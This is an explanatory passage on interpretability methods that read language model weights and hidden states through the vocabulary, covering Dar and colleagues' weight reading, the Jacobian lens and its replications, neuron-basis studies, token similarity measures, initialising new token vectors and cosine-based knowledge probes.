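Dar and colleagues interpret a model's weights without running it on any text. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer has a key vector k and a value vector v. The dot product of k with the incoming state determines how active the neuron is, and the neuron adds v, scaled by that activity, to the residual stream. Scoring every token y by w_y·v shows which tokens the neuron makes more likely, if later layers don't change its contribution.

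In GPT-2 Medium, which has tied weights, the top tokens for one feed-forward vector in layer 21 were "July", "February", "January" and other months. For an attention head, multiplying its weights by the token matrix on both sides gives a score for every pair of tokens. One head's highest-scoring pairs matched "Anne", "Marie" and "Elizabeth" with "woman" or "women".

Dar and colleagues did not pick these examples at random. They chose the attention heads by hand and took the neurons from the roughly 5% whose key and value shared at least 15 of their top 100 tokens.

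Keys are also harder to justify reading this way than values. A value becomes part of the hidden state, so w_y·v is its direct contribution to a token's logit, apart from the final normalisation. A key, like an output vector, is something that the model multiplies a hidden state by. Comparing a key with an output vector therefore has the same problem as comparing two output vectors, because the result depends on the coordinates. Rewriting the key's dot product with the hidden state in terms of logits gives a different score for each token:

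w_yᵀ (WᵀW)⁻¹ k

This closely resembles whitened similarity, but without centring. Dar and colleagues found that it did not work well for making readable lists, while the plain dot product w_y·k did. They conjecture that the dot product works because training uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them. With tied weights, w_y·k also measures how strongly the token's input embedding would activate the neuron. In an untied model, measuring this would require the input matrix.

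They also used the vocabulary to transfer weights between models, converting a film-review classifier's weights to the coordinates of a model that had only been pretrained. Without further training, the combined model reached 70% accuracy in only 30% of cases, on a test where guessing gives 50%. Token vectors can therefore provide rough common coordinates for two models.

### The Jacobian lens

The newest of these methods corrects for the layers that the logit lens skips, without training the map to match the final prediction. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it at Anthropic. It has three steps:

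1. Run the model on 1,000 prompts that resemble its pretraining text. For each layer and position, calculate how a small change to the hidden state would change the final layer's state at that position and at all later ones. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian.
2. Average the Jacobians over positions and prompts. This gives one square matrix, J_ℓ, for each layer.
3. Multiply a hidden state by J_ℓ, then apply the final normalisation, the unembedding matrix and softmax.

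Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The logit lens is the Jacobian lens with J_ℓ set to the identity matrix. In the toy example, J_ℓ swaps the two coordinates, so the Jacobian lens turns (1, 2) back into (2, 1) and recovers the right logits.

Because the average includes later positions, the lens lists words that a hidden state tends to make the model produce at some point, not only the next word. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the readings included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. However, readings from roughly the first third of the layers were noisy, and a concept can appear in the list only if it has a single token of its own.

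The Jacobian lens drops the assumption that all layers use the same directions, but it still assumes that an average linear effect fairly summarizes layers that respond differently to each context. That average depends on the texts used to fit the lens. According to *Sparse Readout Prism*, lenses fitted on English and on Chinese give readouts in different languages for the same hidden state. The paper's method splits the unembedding matrix into sparse features using only the weights, which avoids having to choose texts. The same feature was dominant under both lenses for 77 of 80 prompts.

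### How well the readings work

The neurons that Dar and colleagues read have a poor reputation among interpretability researchers because one neuron often becomes active on several unrelated kinds of text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the Jacobian lens to examine what neurons add to the residual stream instead of which text activates them. They tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

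A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, and its contribution kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an untied model, added "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on when the neuron was active did not mention "John". Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact.

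Whether the "John" neuron looks consistent also depends on the unit of meaning an analyst chooses. Its two uses share only a name, so it looks consistent when read by token but not when read by sense.

In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether such readings are useful. They or a Claude agent chose neurons using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and Jacobian lens readings. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled data. Steering models with the chosen neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Because the selection combined three kinds of information, the results do not show how much the lens contributed.

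Replications on open models have had mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. It distinguishes the scientific claim that a model stores some intermediate variables in a "cognitive space" from the methodological claim that both lenses can find this space and that the Jacobian lens is better at it. *JLence*, a reimplementation for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, checked its Jacobians against the measured effects of small changes. The two agreed to within 1 or 2%, which confirms that the Jacobians were calculated correctly but not that the lens's readings are accurate.

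In a small test on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens did worse than the older logit lens at ranking the correct answer in all 11 layers tested, and the answer reached the top ten only in the last of those layers. The test fitted the lens on 30 texts instead of 1,000, but refitting it on 150 hardly changed the result. GPT-2 is also far smaller than Sonnet 4.5 or Qwen 3.6 27B, so it may have fewer intermediate results to find.

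Researchers are still changing the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version called the J++ lens, which groups similar hidden states, fits a Jacobian to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests it found intermediate variables more reliably than the original, although they call the results preliminary. WorkspaceBench is a benchmark for comparing such methods, and mischief (2026), in *the logit lens zoo*, recommends it as a guide to the tasks a lens should do well on.

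### What a good reading proves

A successful reading shows that a hidden state or a neuron's contribution aligns with the right output vectors. Training optimises this alignment at the last layer, so it is not surprising that the reading also works in some earlier layers. It does not show that the distance between two output vectors tracks meaning.

In an untied model with RMSNorm, multiplying a column of the unembedding matrix by a constant and dividing its matching gain by the same constant can change the cosines between output vectors without changing any prediction. The readings from every layer also stay the same, because both lenses apply the gain and then the matrix. In the toy vocabulary, the readings can therefore be perfect whether the cosine between "cat" and "the" is 0.88 or −0.61.

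A readable list gives some information about how output vectors relate to each other. If the top tokens for a neuron's value vector are the names of the months, the output vectors for the months must share a component along that direction. But this component can be a small part of each vector. Suppose it has a size of 5 for every month, and the rest of each vector has a size of 20 and is unrelated to the other months. The neuron's list can then consist entirely of months, even though the cosine between "July" and "June" is only 25/425, or 0.06. If the vector for "Julie" has the same length and shares a component of 10 with "July" because of their similar spelling, the cosine for that pair is 100/425, or 0.24. "Julie" then ranks well above "June" among the nearest neighbours of "July".

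So a month neuron is evidence for a direction that represents months, which is relevant to the direction test but is little evidence about the neighbour test. Like the lists from singular directions, it also needs to be compared with random directions, using the same output vectors.

### Comparing tokens through the later layers

The Jacobian lens can also be turned into a way of comparing tokens. Multiplying each output vector by the transpose of J_ℓ gives the direction in layer ℓ that makes its token more likely. The dot product of two such directions is

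(J_ℓᵀ w_a)·(J_ℓᵀ w_b) = w_aᵀ J_ℓ J_ℓᵀ w_b

This similarity measure is also fitted to the model, but it uses J_ℓ J_ℓᵀ where whitening uses the inverse covariance. Two tokens score high if similar changes in layer ℓ would promote both. The measure still depends on the coordinates of layer ℓ.

Elie's *J-space, open models* calculated these directions for 4,096 common tokens in several open models. An AI agent ran the experiments and wrote most of the text. In the middle layers, the vectors occupied the equivalent of only 200 to 600 equally important directions. This may be because related words share directions, but unrelated words would also share them if J_ℓ had strong effects along only a few.

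Elie also compared the tables of dot products between tokens, after centring, using a score that is 1 for identical geometry and near 0 for unrelated random tables. Two fits of the lens to one model scored about 0.997. Different models scored 0.5 to 0.7 at matching depths, so they group tokens in partly similar ways. The experiment did not use human ratings, so it doesn't show how far that similarity concerns meaning.

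According to the work on dual steering, a direction that measures how much a hidden state favours a token is not necessarily the best one to add to that state to steer the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) nevertheless counts the use of such directions in interventions as an advantage over the logit and tuned lenses, which are mainly used for decoding.

### Combining vectors for topics and new tokens

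Some methods combine output vectors directly. Dar and colleagues averaged the vectors for "cm", "kg" and "inches", then ranked GPT-2 Medium's neurons by their dot product with the average. They found neurons related to measurement this way, and used similar averages to find neurons related to programming and animals. The results were easier to interpret when they first subtracted the mean of all the token vectors, as one would expect when the vectors share an offset.

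Averages are also useful when a developer adds a token to a trained model and has to choose its first output vector. A vector of zeros looks neutral but can be disastrous, because its logit is always 0. If a large offset gives 50,000 existing tokens logits of about −30, the new token gets more than 99.99% of the probability. The mean output vector μ is much safer. The exponential function is convex, so for n existing tokens

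exp(h·μ) ≤ (1/n) Σ_v exp(h·w_v)

The new token's probability therefore cannot exceed 1/(n + 1) in any context. In the toy vocabulary with h = (2, 1), the mean vector has a logit of 2.93 and a probability of 24.9%, just under the limit of 25%.

This barely changes the model's predictions when the vocabulary is large, but the new vector contains no information about the new word. Averaging the vectors of a few related tokens can add some information. The new token's logit is then the average of theirs in every context, so a vector halfway between "cat" and "dog" is a sensible start for "hamster" if all three words appear after similar text. The method relies on these shared contexts and doesn't require cosine similarity. If the developer uses cosine similarity to choose the related tokens, junk hubs could be among them.

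Averaging the vectors of a word's pieces makes less sense on the output side, because the pieces follow different contexts. For "teaspoon", the vector for "teasp" alone is a better starting point, since it already has to match the contexts that come before the whole word. An untied model also needs an input embedding for the new token, which depends more on the text that follows the word.

### Cosine in place of logits

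A knowledge probe tests whether a model has learned a fact, typically by ranking possible answers to a question. *Cosine Similarity as Logits?* (Jinno, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a probe that compares embedding vectors from generative models by cosine. What such a probe can reveal about the unembedding matrix depends on which vectors it compares.

When cosine similarity compares the final hidden state with each candidate's output vector, the hidden state's length doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every candidate. Cosine then differs from the logit only in ignoring the length of each candidate's vector. This could help if length mainly reflects how common a word is, but it can also change the answer, as it does for "dog" in the toy vocabulary. A correct answer under cosine would show that the hidden state contains the fact in a readable form, but not that the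 model would produce it.

If both vectors are embeddings of whole passages, the comparison doesn't use the rows of the unembedding matrix, so the probe's accuracy is not evidence about the geometry of those rows.
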